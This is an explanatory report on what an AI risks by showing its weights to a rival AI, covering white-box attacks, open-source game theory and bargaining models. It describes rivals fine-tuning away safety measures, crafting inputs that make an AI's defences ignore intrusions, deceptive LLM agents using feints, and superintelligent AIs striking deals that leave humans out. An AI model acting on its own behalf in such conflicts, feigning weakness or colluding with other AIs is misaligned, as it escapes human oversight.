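# The strategic costs to an AI of showing its weights to a rival

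## What it means for one AI to show its weights to another

Weights are the learned numbers in a neural network that, with its architecture, determine how it responds to any input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes data passing through layers of simple processing units, with each weight setting the strength of one connection between units. During training, an algorithm adjusts those strengths whenever the model makes a mistake. The weights aren't written by hand, and a large model has many billions of them, so nobody can read them the way a programmer reads source code. But anyone with the weights, knowledge of the architecture and enough computing hardware can run the model.

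People consider showing weights to a rival when they imagine two AI systems that have different goals, act on their own behalf, and would both like a deal but have no reason to trust each other's word. In a mutual disclosure, each would open its weights to the other. However, weights that show an AI would keep a bargain may also show its rival how to beat that AI.

### Black-box and white-box access

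Someone who uses a chatbot through a website has black-box access, which means they can only send the model inputs and see its outputs. Someone with white-box access can read the model's weights and internal activity, and so can run and study a private copy. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares what each kind of access lets an outside auditor do. The auditor in the paper is friendly, but a rival could use the same techniques.

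White-box access lets an observer read all of a model's activations, the values its units take on as it processes a sentence. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. Instead of only trying examples and looking at the answers, an auditor with this access can train a classifier, a small sorting program, to predict from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably does not represent the user's politics at all, which is better evidence against pandering than any number of even-handed replies. A rival could use the same method to check whether an AI intends to break a treaty, which makes disclosure appealing, but disclosure is also dangerous because the rival could learn the worst terms the AI would accept.

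White-box access also lets an inspector calculate how each part of an input changes the output. Let *f*(*x*, *w*) be some score of the model's output, where *x* is the input and *w* the weights. An inspector who has *w* can compute the gradient, the rate at which *f* changes as each component of *x* changes, in a single backward pass through the network. An attacker who wants a high score can shift every component slightly in the direction that raises *f*, recalculate the gradient, and repeat. Without *w*, the simplest method is to change the components one at a time and observe the score, so a single step takes roughly *n* queries for an input with *n* components. For this reason, Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones. Language models are harder to attack this way than image models because a word cannot shift by a small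 amount, though researchers have found several ways around that.

A rival that holds a copy of the weights can run as many trials as its hardware allows, each from the same starting point, without query limits or an owner reading the logs. It could rehearse a negotiation ten thousand times, then begin the real one with the opening that worked. It could also train the copy further. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety measures built into large language models.

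What Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access falls between these two kinds. The outsider can run any analysis on the model through an interface but cannot take the weights away. It can still calculate gradients, however, and might use them to develop an attack that it can use after the inspection.

Weights are also only part of an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which adds filters, web access and other software around the model. An AI's current plan may be in its working notes rather than its weights. The weights hold something closer to a disposition, meaning what the model would do in a given situation. To find that out, a rival would have to guess the situation and run its copy of the model.

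AI companies rarely grant this much access, even to people they have invited. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that companies often restrict outside evaluators to black-box access and give them only days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also describes black-box access as typical of third-party evaluations. Charnock and colleagues list reverse engineering and theft of the weights among the risks of deeper access. They think companies could probably contain these risks with tools that other industries already use, such as non-disclosure agreements, on-site reading rooms and accounts that expire.

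Companies hesitate to give access to auditors, whom they can sue, which is some reason to think an AI should hesitate far more with a rival it perhaps cannot sue. But the companies' reluctance only partly reflects the danger of giving access. It also reflects the staff time required and, as Casper and colleagues note, developers' strong incentives to limit outside access unless the law requires it. Two AIs on the edge of a ruinous fight would also have much more to gain from openness than a company gains from a favourable audit.

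### Why disclose at all

Two parties who would both lose by fighting can usually find a division of the stakes that both prefer to fighting. They may still fail to agree on it because of private information, which is what only one party knows about itself, such as its strength or its willingness to fight. Each has a reason to exaggerate, so neither believes the other's claims. Or they may agree on the terms but doubt each other's promise to keep them.

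People have only clumsy ways to prove their intentions and commitments to each other, such as hostages, deposits, reputations, and treaties with inspectors. Some writers on conflict between AIs hope that software could do better. An AI could give its counterpart a copy of itself to examine and test until the counterpart was satisfied about what the AI wants and which commitments bind it. Game theory gives this hope some support. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains how two programs that read each other's code can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) reports experiments in which cooperation rose as the programs became more transparent.

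However, the gain depends on the game. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies a one-sided version, in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn what it is about to do. If lack of trust is the only obstacle to a deal, as when an investor fears that a company's AI will steal her savings, simulation can leave both players better off. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, it benefits only the player who simulates. If cooperation depends on the simulated player keeping something private, simulation harms both. Real rivals are likely to have both shared and conflicting interests, so the theory alone does not settle whether they should show each other their weights.

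### The Hotz objection

In August 2023 George Hotz, a programmer who first became known for hacking consumer devices, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who argues that superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity. Much of their disagreement was about whether several superintelligent AIs could make deals with one another and leave humans out. Yudkowsky thought they could, because they would see that fighting wastes what they are fighting over, and would be motivated and clever enough to find a way to avoid it. Hotz expected them to keep betraying each other indefinitely, and took some comfort from this.

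Hotz set out his reasons the next day, writing as geohot in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, had shown that cooperation was possible between "modal agents", idealised programs that act on what they can prove about each other. Hotz was 99% sure that two complex systems in the real world, short of time, could not cooperate this way. The result also assumed that each program could read the other's source code, and Hotz wrote that handing over his code in a negotiation is "the last thing I want to do". In the debate, he had also argued that sharing code creates security risks and that rival AIs would have every incentive to send false information.

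Hotz made several complaints, and answering one does not answer the others. Better tools for understanding neural networks would weaken the complaint that no practical AI could prove anything about another. Tamper-proof hardware that verifies what a machine is running might solve the problem of fake weights. Neither would make it safer for an AI to show its weights. If anything, they would make it more dangerous, because an inspector that has the real weights and understands them well is best equipped to misuse them.

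To consider the security objection separately from the others, this report assumes from here on that the weights shown are genuine and that the inspector can understand them. Both assumptions are generous. Research on programs that read each other's code mostly takes for granted that the code is real, and sceptics have compared reading another AI's network to people trying to build trust by studying each other's brain scans. But if disclosure leaves the AI worse off even under these assumptions, progress in verification and interpretability alone will not fix that.

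### Five things a rival could gain

The costs of disclosure fall under five heads.

- Adversarial inputs, which are inputs or ways of playing designed to make a particular model fail: the rival could search the weights for a string of characters that makes the AI's defences ignore an intrusion.
- Copying: the rival could run the file as its own and get, for the price of the hardware, abilities of a kind that now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch.
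- Exposed plans: the rival could describe the present crisis to its private copy and watch which data centre the copy moves to protect first.
- Exposed bargaining limits, a bargaining limit being the worst deal a party would accept rather than walk away: a rival that learns an AI would settle for 30% of a disputed resource has no reason to offer it 40%.
- Levers for manipulation: the rival could try thousands of threats, flatteries and appeals to fairness on the copy, and bring to the talks the one that made it give way.

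The harms from showing weights occur at different times. If the rival learns the AI's bargaining limit, this hurts the AI during negotiations but matters much less once the two have signed a deal. An adversarial input the rival finds may be useless until the deal breaks down, and then decide the outcome. If the rival copies the AI's abilities, this harms the AI even if the peace holds, since the rival keeps those abilities either way.

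The strategic disadvantages don't simply cancel out when both AIs show their weights. The more capable AI gives away more in a copy of its weights than it gets in return. If each AI knows how to make the other fail, that symmetry might deter both from attacking, or each might see a reason to strike first.

*Conditional Recall* (2025), a paper on sharing private information, describes the underlying commitment problem: parties cannot credibly commit to leave information unexploited once they have it. A rival's promise to use the weights only for checking has this problem. Conditional disclosure, in which an AI reveals information only if the other side is bound to agreed terms on its use, would help to the extent that those terms can be made binding.

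### A copy cannot be recalled

An AI cannot take back its weights once a rival has the file. Most other mistakes in a negotiation allow some repair, such as withdrawing an offer or changing the guards after an inspector's visit. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of models whose developers publish the weights, notes that nobody can recall such a model after release and that users can bypass its built-in safeguards by further training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also treats the spread of risk from released weights as irreversible. Both documents concern public release. Disclosure to a single rival is narrower, but the rival can pass the file on, and it cannot easily prove that it has deleted every copy.

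The owner can limit the damage by retraining. The new weights may no longer fail on adversarial inputs that worked on the old ones, and if the owner's plans or priorities change, the rival's knowledge of them becomes outdated. But the rival keeps the abilities in the old copy, and retraining a large model takes time and money.

Retraining to fix the weaknesses that disclosure exposed also voids the assurance it gave, because the rival inspected and came to trust the old weights. The owner must then either show the new weights, which exposes new weaknesses, or ask the rival to trust a model it has not seen. If the owner instead promises not to retrain, it keeps the rival's trust but leaves its known weaknesses in place. How bad this is depends on two things nobody has had to find out in practice: how much an AI would have to change to be safe again, and whether it could do so without altering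 the parts that carry its commitments.

No two AIs are publicly known to have exchanged weights to settle a conflict, so all the evidence on what they would lose by doing so is indirect. It comes from mathematical models of players who can read or verify each other, from experiments in which researchers attack models or read their internals, from what happened after companies lost or released their weights, and from the experience of states that let foreign inspectors into their weapons sites.

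## Theory: games in which each player reads the other's program

Theorists usually test the value of readable code on the Prisoner's Dilemma, because ordinary players of that game cannot reach the outcome they both prefer. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives one player's payoffs, and the game is symmetric.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
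|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Each player gets more by defecting, whether the other cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). So both defect and get 1, although both would get 3 if they cooperated. Promising to cooperate doesn't help, since a player who has promised still gains by defecting.

### A program that cooperates only with its copy

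In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed that each player submit a computer program instead of choosing a move directly. Each program receives the other's source code and then outputs "cooperate" or "defect". A program equilibrium is a pair of programs for which neither player would gain by submitting a different one. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes the simplest program that can sustain cooperation, which game theorists call CliqueBot. It cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

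Suppose both owners submit CliqueBot. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each owner gets 3. If one owner submits a different program instead, the opposing CliqueBot defects, and the owner who switched gets 1 if the new program defects or 0 if it cooperates. Both are worse than 3, so neither owner has a reason to switch. In the ordinary game, a player who switches to defection gets 5 because the other player's move stays the same. Here the other program reads the changed text and defects, so the owner who switched can't get 5.

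CliqueBot's owner loses nothing by publishing it. A rival can do little with the text except copy it, which would benefit the owner. Tennenholtz also proved more generally that programs that read each other can sustain any payoffs the players could reach in the game, as long as each player gets at least the amount the others could hold it down to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because no player can do better than defect against a program that always defects.

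CliqueBot is very fragile. As Cooper and colleagues point out, if two people write slightly different versions of it, the programs will defect against each other. Two AIs with different goals would almost certainly have different weights, so they would defect every time if they compared weights this way.

### DupocBot

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) proposed a more robust program in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches all proofs up to some length *k* in a fixed system of logic for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It does not check whether the other program's text resembles its own.

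A rival that reads DupocBot's code and learns *k* still can't get the 5, because DupocBot would have to cooperate while the rival's program defects. DupocBot cooperates only after finding a proof that the rival's program cooperates, and a sound system of logic proves only true statements, so DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects. This protection doesn't depend on the rival's ignorance. DupocBot can end up with 5, 3 or 1, but never 0. However, it also defects against a program that would have cooperated but is too complicated for anyone to prove so.

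Two copies of DupocBot can cooperate with each other, even though the condition looks circular because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb: if a system can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true", it can prove *P* itself. Let *P* be "DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot". If *P* had a short enough proof, DupocBot would find it and cooperate, which would make *P* true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove *P*. When *k* is large enough, the search finds a proof and both copies cooperate. Neither owner can gain by switching programs, because DupocBot doesn't cooperate with a program that defects against it, so no program can earn 5 against it.

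CupodBot is less safe than DupocBot because it cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, by Colomban Duclaux and colleagues, shows what happens when the two meet. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns either program into the other, and turns any proof about them into another proof of the same length. The two must therefore make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and gets 5, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. CupodBot has DupocBot's full code but cannot prove within *k* that DupocBot defects. A program is much safer to publish if it defects when it finds no proof.

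### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that have less information about each other. In this model, each program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief lists the programs the opponent might be and gives a probability for each. The program works out what it would do against each candidate and adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total reaches its caution level. For example, a program with caution 0.8 would cooperate if the total were 0.85 and defect if it were 0.75.

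The researchers measured transparency, *t*, as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's program that a signal removes. The formula is *t* = 1 − *H*(*B* | *S*) / *H*(*B*), where *B* is the opponent's program, *S* is the signal and *H* is uncertainty in bits. Eight equally likely programs give 3 bits of uncertainty, so a signal with *t* = 0.48 removes about 1.4 bits.

They tested a library of eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, one program that always cooperates and one that always defects. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They blurred the programs' view of each other in two ways. In one, a program could be mistaken for another with similar behaviour, and in the other, for one with similar code. They computed the equilibria for each level of transparency and caution. They also simulated evolution from 1,000 random starting populations, with programs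 that earned more than the average becoming more common. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium.

| Caution level | Similar behaviour blurred | Similar code blurred |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change is abrupt. With caution 0.8 and similar behaviour blurred, every equilibrium at *t* = 0.47 is mutual defection, but at 0.48 full cooperation becomes possible and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in a few narrow bands where they cycle and cooperate about a fifth of the time. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency.

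The exact thresholds depend on an assumption about how long certain proofs must be, which is an open question in logic. Under the opposite assumption, programs still cooperate at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels they also cooperate at some lower levels of transparency and not at others.

Unless both sides demand certainty, they can therefore cooperate with much less than full disclosure. But what they disclose matters a great deal. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the opponent sees, the game becomes the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma again. This problem arises when the opponent only sees how a program responds to a set of test inputs, because the owner can submit a program that cooperates on the tests and defects elsewhere. An AI could therefore reveal a lot about itself and earn no trust. DupocBot also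 loses its guarantee under partial transparency, because its proofs are about the candidates on its list, and the real opponent may not behave like any of them.

This model attaches no penalty to transparency, so the experiments measure only its benefits, though one result hints at a disadvantage. With full transparency, all 1,000 populations drawn from the eight programs ended in full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one. Adding two "troll" programs reduced the share of populations that reached full cooperation to 97.5%. One of the trolls cooperates with every program, even one that always defects, unless it recognises DupocBot's code. It cannot exploit DupocBot, but it can treat it worse than every other program.

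### Language models as readers

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models read and write the programs. To test reading, they took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked each model to predict, from the code alone, whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time with comments removed and descriptive class names replaced. It was still right 84.2% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a random string, so it was mostly following the logic of the code. Models did significantly worse on strategies that use random numbers. Current models would probably score higher than these 2025 ones.

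The researchers then had agents play each other. Each agent ran on the model Kimi-K2 and wrote a Python program to play a ten-round game. After seeing the results and its opponent's program, it wrote a new one, for ten programs in all. Some agents were told to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive wherever it helped. The deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation, and only they regularly used feints, meaning code that serves mainly to mislead the opponent. But they did not substantially outscore their opponents, and they took only a moderate amount from the cooperative agents, both in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and in the Coin Game, where players on a grid can grab coins at each other's expense.

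Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner got less reassuring results when they simulated populations in which higher-scoring agents multiply. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their score took over completely. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable.

It's also unclear how much of this was due to readable code. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first of the ten meta-rounds, and after that the agents mainly responded to how earlier games had gone. Before writing each program, an agent wrote out its strategy in plain language, which its opponent never saw.

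### The cost of being predicted

When the other player can foresee its move, an AI gains in the Prisoner's Dilemma but loses in matching pennies. In matching pennies, the AI and its rival each show a coin, heads or tails. If the coins match, the AI pays the rival 1, and if they differ, the rival pays the AI 1.

Suppose the AI shows heads with probability *p*. If the rival shows heads, the AI averages (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*. If the rival shows tails, it averages 2*p* − 1. A rival who knows *p* will choose whichever is worse for the AI, so the AI averages −|2*p* − 1|. At *p* = 0.6 that is −0.2. At *p* = 0.5 it is 0, which is the best the AI can guarantee, and the rival gains nothing from knowing *p*. But a rival who can predict which side the AI will show each time will always match it, so the AI averages −1 whatever *p* is.

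An AI with more options can lose more when a rival foresees its choice. In their 2023 paper on simulation, Kovařík and colleagues describe a version in which each player picks a whole number from 1 to *N*. With ten numbers, a rival who has to guess matches the AI's pick one time in ten, so the AI averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the rival can foresee the pick, the AI gets −1 again. Conflicts involve many choices like this, such as where to post guards or when to send a convoy.

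An AI can show its weights without revealing these choices if it uses a random number to make them. The weights then show only the probability of each action. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors using a random number generator. A rival who can read only the robot's probabilities gains no advantage from learning that it plays each move a third of the time, but a rival who can also predict the generator's output wins every game.

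In matching pennies, the AI would disclose weights that choose heads half the time. Once the rival had its copy, the AI would draw a random bit from a physical source, such as electronic noise, and use it to choose heads or tails. The rival could run its copy a million times and see heads in about half the runs, but it couldn't predict the AI's actual choice, so the AI's average payoff would return to 0.

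The AI must draw the random bit after disclosure. If it had already stored the bit where the rival could look, or if the rival had copied the starting value of its random number generator, the rival would know the bit in advance. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of an owner who picks at random between a robot that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors. Anyone who reads the chosen robot's program knows its move, even though the owner chose it at random.

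Randomness also makes promises less reliable. In the 2024 paper's main example, Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000. If she lends and the robot cooperates, she and Bob gain $20,000 each. If it steals the money, she loses $100,000 and Bob gains it. She can refuse to lend, and she can pay $2,000 to inspect the robot before deciding. If inspection shows exactly what the robot will do, the 2023 paper's method, applied to these numbers, has Bob send a thieving robot 2% of the time and Alice inspect 80% of the time. On average, she gains $17,600 and he gains $20,000.

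Now suppose inspection shows only the robot's probabilities. If the robot cooperates with probability *q*, Alice's expected gain from lending is 20*q* − 100(1 − *q*) thousand dollars, which is positive when *q* is above 5/6. Bob can therefore send a robot that cooperates just over 5/6 of the time, and Alice will still lend after inspecting it. But her expected gain is then almost zero, which doesn't cover the $2,000 cost of inspecting. So she won't inspect, Bob has no reason to send an honest robot, and she refuses the loan, leaving both with nothing.

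Kovařík and colleagues show that the deal can survive if Alice can also make a safer loan, with a smaller profit and a smaller possible loss. To keep her from choosing the safer loan, Bob must send a robot that cooperates about 88% of the time, and at that rate inspection is worth paying for.

The result also assumes that Alice does whatever is best for her once she has read the robot. If she could bind herself to refuse any robot that might steal, Bob would have to send a fully reliable one. She might be able to do this if the disclosure were mutual, because Bob could read her rule too. So an AI should probably randomise where it posts its guards, but not whether it will keep a treaty.

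### Which games reward being read

Being read helps a player when the other side is holding back for fear of what that player will do, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Alice's loan. Being read can even help a player at the reader's expense. In one game from the 2023 paper by Kovařík and colleagues, the player who might be read ordinarily gets 1 and the reader gets 2, because everyone knows which move the first player will prefer. If the reader can see the move in advance, the first player can commit to a different one, the reader has to adapt, and the payoffs are reversed. Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, is similar. A driver wins if the other can see that it will not swerve. But if both drivers are readable, both will want to be the one that cannot swerve, so mutual disclosure may not help.

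Being read hurts a player when the reader profits by anticipating its move, as in matching pennies. It can hurt both players when a deal depends on a secret. In the 2023 paper's example, two partners can earn 100 each from a joint project, after which one of them locks its share behind a four-letter password. The other would end up with 200 if it guessed the password but would go to jail if it guessed wrong, so with 456,976 possible passwords it won't try. If it could foresee the password, it would steal the money, so the first partner would turn the project down. The 2024 paper shows that the partners can still cooperate if the password is generated randomly and the reader can learn only the probabilities, because the password then stays secret.

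### From short programs to whole networks

CliqueBot and DupocBot are each a few lines of code for one game. An opponent that reads the code learns only how the program plays that game, which is what the program's owner wants. A network capable of negotiating a treaty would also hold private information and have weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, and randomising does not protect these. A fresh random number can hide which site the AI will guard tonight, but not the worst terms it would accept, if its weights already determine them.

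Theorists also assume that reading a program gives nobody new moves. CliqueBot's threat works because it can hold a defector's payoff down to 1. If reading the AI's weights gave a rival a move worth more than 3 to it whatever the AI did, the threat would fail and cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium. Their models also assign no value to a copy of the program.

The benefits of being read are less certain for networks, too. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about a large neural network's output. Without a proof, DupocBot would defect, which is safe but loses the benefits of cooperation. They favour programs that run the opponent instead. The simplest cooperates outright with a small probability. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and cooperates only if the simulated opponent does. The small probability keeps two such programs from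 simulating each other forever. This works even on a network that nobody understands, but each side must be able to run a copy of the other, and disclosure is dangerous because it gives a rival that ability.

Researchers who wanted agents to read each other have mostly avoided this problem by having them read something other than neural networks. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had language models write strategies as source code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used source code, and Duclaux and colleagues say that work is still needed to get from their toy programs to large neural networks. An AI might do better to send a simple program to negotiate for it than to show its whole network, provided its rival could check that the program controlled what the AI would do.

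## Theory: bargaining when proof of strength exposes a weakness

In the games where programs read each other's code, everyone knows the payoffs and what each player can do. Two AIs in a real dispute would each have private information, and an AI that opened its weights to prove one fact about itself would also reveal others.

### Why rational rivals fight

War destroys things that both sides want, so it's puzzling that rational states fight instead of agreeing to the result they expect. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates the puzzle with two states dividing $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Any split that gives each state more than $30 is therefore better for both than war.

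More generally, suppose side A would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cause A and B losses of *a* and *b*, measured as shares of the stakes. A's bargaining limit is *p* − *a*, and B would rather fight than let A have more than *p* + *b*. Both sides prefer any division between these limits to war, and the gap between the limits equals their combined losses, *a* + *b*. So a peaceful deal always exists, as long as the sides can divide the stakes finely and don't enjoy gambling.

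Two states may still fail to reach a deal if they disagree about who would win. If each is certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 satisfies both. But two rational states with the same information would make the same estimate, so their disagreement must come from private information. They could share that information and save the cost of the war, and Fearon asks why they don't.

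One obstacle to a bargain is that each side has an incentive to exaggerate its strength, so its rival cannot rely on its claims alone. States instead send signals that a weak side would be afraid to send, such as mobilising troops, but these carry a real risk of war. An AI could remove this obstacle by showing a rival its genuine weights, if the rival could understand them, because a weak AI would not have a strong AI's weights to show.

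The other obstacle would remain, because states also hide their strength when revealing it would make them easier to beat, as Fearon points out. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had good intelligence on Russian weaknesses in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. Its government was willing to compromise and might have got better terms if Russia had known all this, but explaining how it planned to win could have ruined the plan.

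China faced a similar choice in Korea in 1950. It secretly moved more than 300,000 troops into the north, while American commanders estimated that there were at most about 70,000. The secrecy made China's surprise attack devastating, but it also meant that the troops could not deter the American advance. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2009) explains this with a model in which the rival can prepare for war after hearing a side's demands. Suppose that extra arms cost the rival 0.1 of the stakes. They lower a strong side's chance of victory from 0.7 to 0.5, but a weak side's only from 0.3 to 0.25. The rival will then arm if it thinks the other side is more than one-third likely to be strong. Under some conditions, a strong side will sometimes make the same modest demand as a weak side, accepting worse terms if the talks succeed so that it can surprise the rival if they fail.

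An AI with readable weights could prove its strength directly, which the strong side in Slantchev's model can't do. Proof would help the AI in the talks, but if the talks broke down anyway, it would face a better-prepared enemy.

### Unravelling

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published arguments that anyone who can prove a private fact will usually end up doing so. Suppose an AI's strength is a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and a rival makes concessions in proportion to the strength it expects. If no AI disclosed its strength, the rival would expect 5.5, so an AI with strength 10 would gain by proving it. Once the 10s disclose, the average among the silent AIs falls to 5, which gives the 9s even more reason to disclose. This continues until only the 1s have nothing to gain from disclosing, so the rival can treat any silent AI as a 1.

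This process is called unravelling. If it applied to weights, AIs could hardly refuse an inspection, because the rival would take a refusal as an admission of weakness. Private information would also seldom cause wars between AIs that could prove what they were.

However, unravelling depends on several conditions. The rival must know that the AI could have proved its strength, and the AI must lose little by proving it. The rival must also be able to adjust its response finely, as *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2022) explains. In a simple example from the paper, a product's quality is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and a customer buys only if she expects at least 0.75. A seller whose product is above 0.5 can prove that and nothing more. The average quality between 0.5 and 1 is 0.75, so the customer buys, and a seller with quality 0.95 gains nothing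 by proving more. A rival that can only attack or hold back resembles this customer, so an AI might deter it without revealing exactly how strong it is.

Finally, the AI must be better off once the rival knows how strong it is. This condition fails if the proof of strength also shows the rival where the AI is vulnerable.

### A strong side that stays silent

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) studies this problem by extending an existing model of war to include a weak point. The paper uses symbols for the quantities, so the numbers below are only illustrative.

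Two sides dispute a territory worth 1. Side 1 offers side 2 a share, and side 2 either accepts or fights. Side 2 wins a war with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Side 2 knows whether it is strong, but side 1 is unsure and puts the chance at 40%.

A strong side 2 expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from war, and a weak one expects 0.2. These are the least each would accept, so side 1 has two sensible offers. It could offer 0.6, which side 2 would accept in either case, and keep 0.4. Or it could offer 0.2, which only a weak side 2 would accept. Side 1 would then keep 0.8 if side 2 was weak and fight a war worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 if side 2 was strong, for an average of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. This is more than 0.4, so side 1 offers 0.2, and a strong side 2 fights a war that wastes 0.2.

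With these numbers, side 1 makes the low offer whenever it thinks side 2 has less than a two-thirds chance of being strong. In general, the threshold is the difference between the two chances of winning, divided by the sum of that difference and the total cost of war. Here that is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or two thirds.

Side 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. If side 1 attacks the right place, it gains 0.05 and side 2 loses 0.15. If it attacks the wrong place, it loses 0.1. Side 1 would lose on average by guessing, so it doesn't attack. But any inspector who can verify side 2's strength will also see where the weak point is.

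If a strong side 2 proves its strength, side 1 raises its offer to 0.6 and then attacks the weak point, leaving side 2 with 0.45. If side 2 stays silent and fights, it gets 0.6. So it stays silent, as a weak side 2 would, and side 1 learns nothing from this. Unravelling never starts, and the sides fight a war that an honest inspection could have prevented.

DiGiovanni and Clifton write that without the weak point, a strong side 2 would prefer to prove its strength. But if side 1 made the only offer, side 2 would be indifferent, because it would get 0.6 whether it proved its strength or fought. Side 2 would gain from disclosure only if it received some of what peace saves.

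Their paper doesn't calculate how large that share must be when the weak point exists, but it's easy to work out from the model. Suppose the bargaining gives side 2 a fraction *k* of the 0.2 saved by avoiding war. After disclosing, it gets 0.6 + 0.2*k* − 0.15, which is more than 0.6 only if *k* is above three quarters. An even split of the savings would leave it with 0.55, so it would still rather fight. If the attack took more than 0.2 from side 2, even all of the savings wouldn't be enough.

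### A deal that binds the reader

Conditional disclosure can prevent this war. Before inspecting anything, side 1 binds itself to give 0.65 to side 2 if side 2 turns out to be strong and 0.2 if it turns out to be weak, and not to attack the weak point in either case. Side 2 discloses only if side 1 is bound to these terms.

| | Strong side 2 gets | Weak side 2 gets | Side 1 gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|
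| Side 2 stays silent | 0.60, by war | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| A strong side 2 discloses without conditions | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Side 2 discloses under the deal | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.62 |

A strong side 2 gains 0.05 compared with fighting, and a weak one loses nothing. Side 1's average payoff rises because it keeps 0.35 when side 2 is strong, instead of the 0.2 it would get from war. Side 1 would do even better if a strong side 2 disclosed without conditions, but side 2 would never agree.

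Side 1 has to make two binding promises. It must promise not to attack, to protect side 2's weak point, and it must promise to keep to the agreed 0.65, because after reading side 2 it will know that side 2 would have accepted 0.6. Side 2 has to prove its strength, because a weak side 2 would also claim to be strong if a claim were enough to get 0.65. The deal therefore needs both binding promises and proof.

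Any price between 0.6 and 0.8 for a strong side 2 would leave both sides better off than silence would. They could still disagree about which price to choose, and the model doesn't determine it.

### The general theorem

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a much more general result, a folk theorem like Tennenholtz's but for players with private information. With conditional disclosure, players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least the payoff the others could hold it down to, including peaceful divisions that waste nothing.

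Suppose the others punish a player with a joint strategy *τ*, which can depend on their own private information. The player doesn't know that information, so it picks the move *m* that gives it the highest average payoff against *τ*. That average is the amount the others can hold the player down to, and its payoff *x* in the deal must be at least as high: *x* ≥ max over *m* of E[*u*(*m*, *τ*)], where *u* is the player's payoff and E is the average over what it doesn't know. The same *τ* must work whatever the player's own secret is, because the others may have to punish it without knowing that secret.

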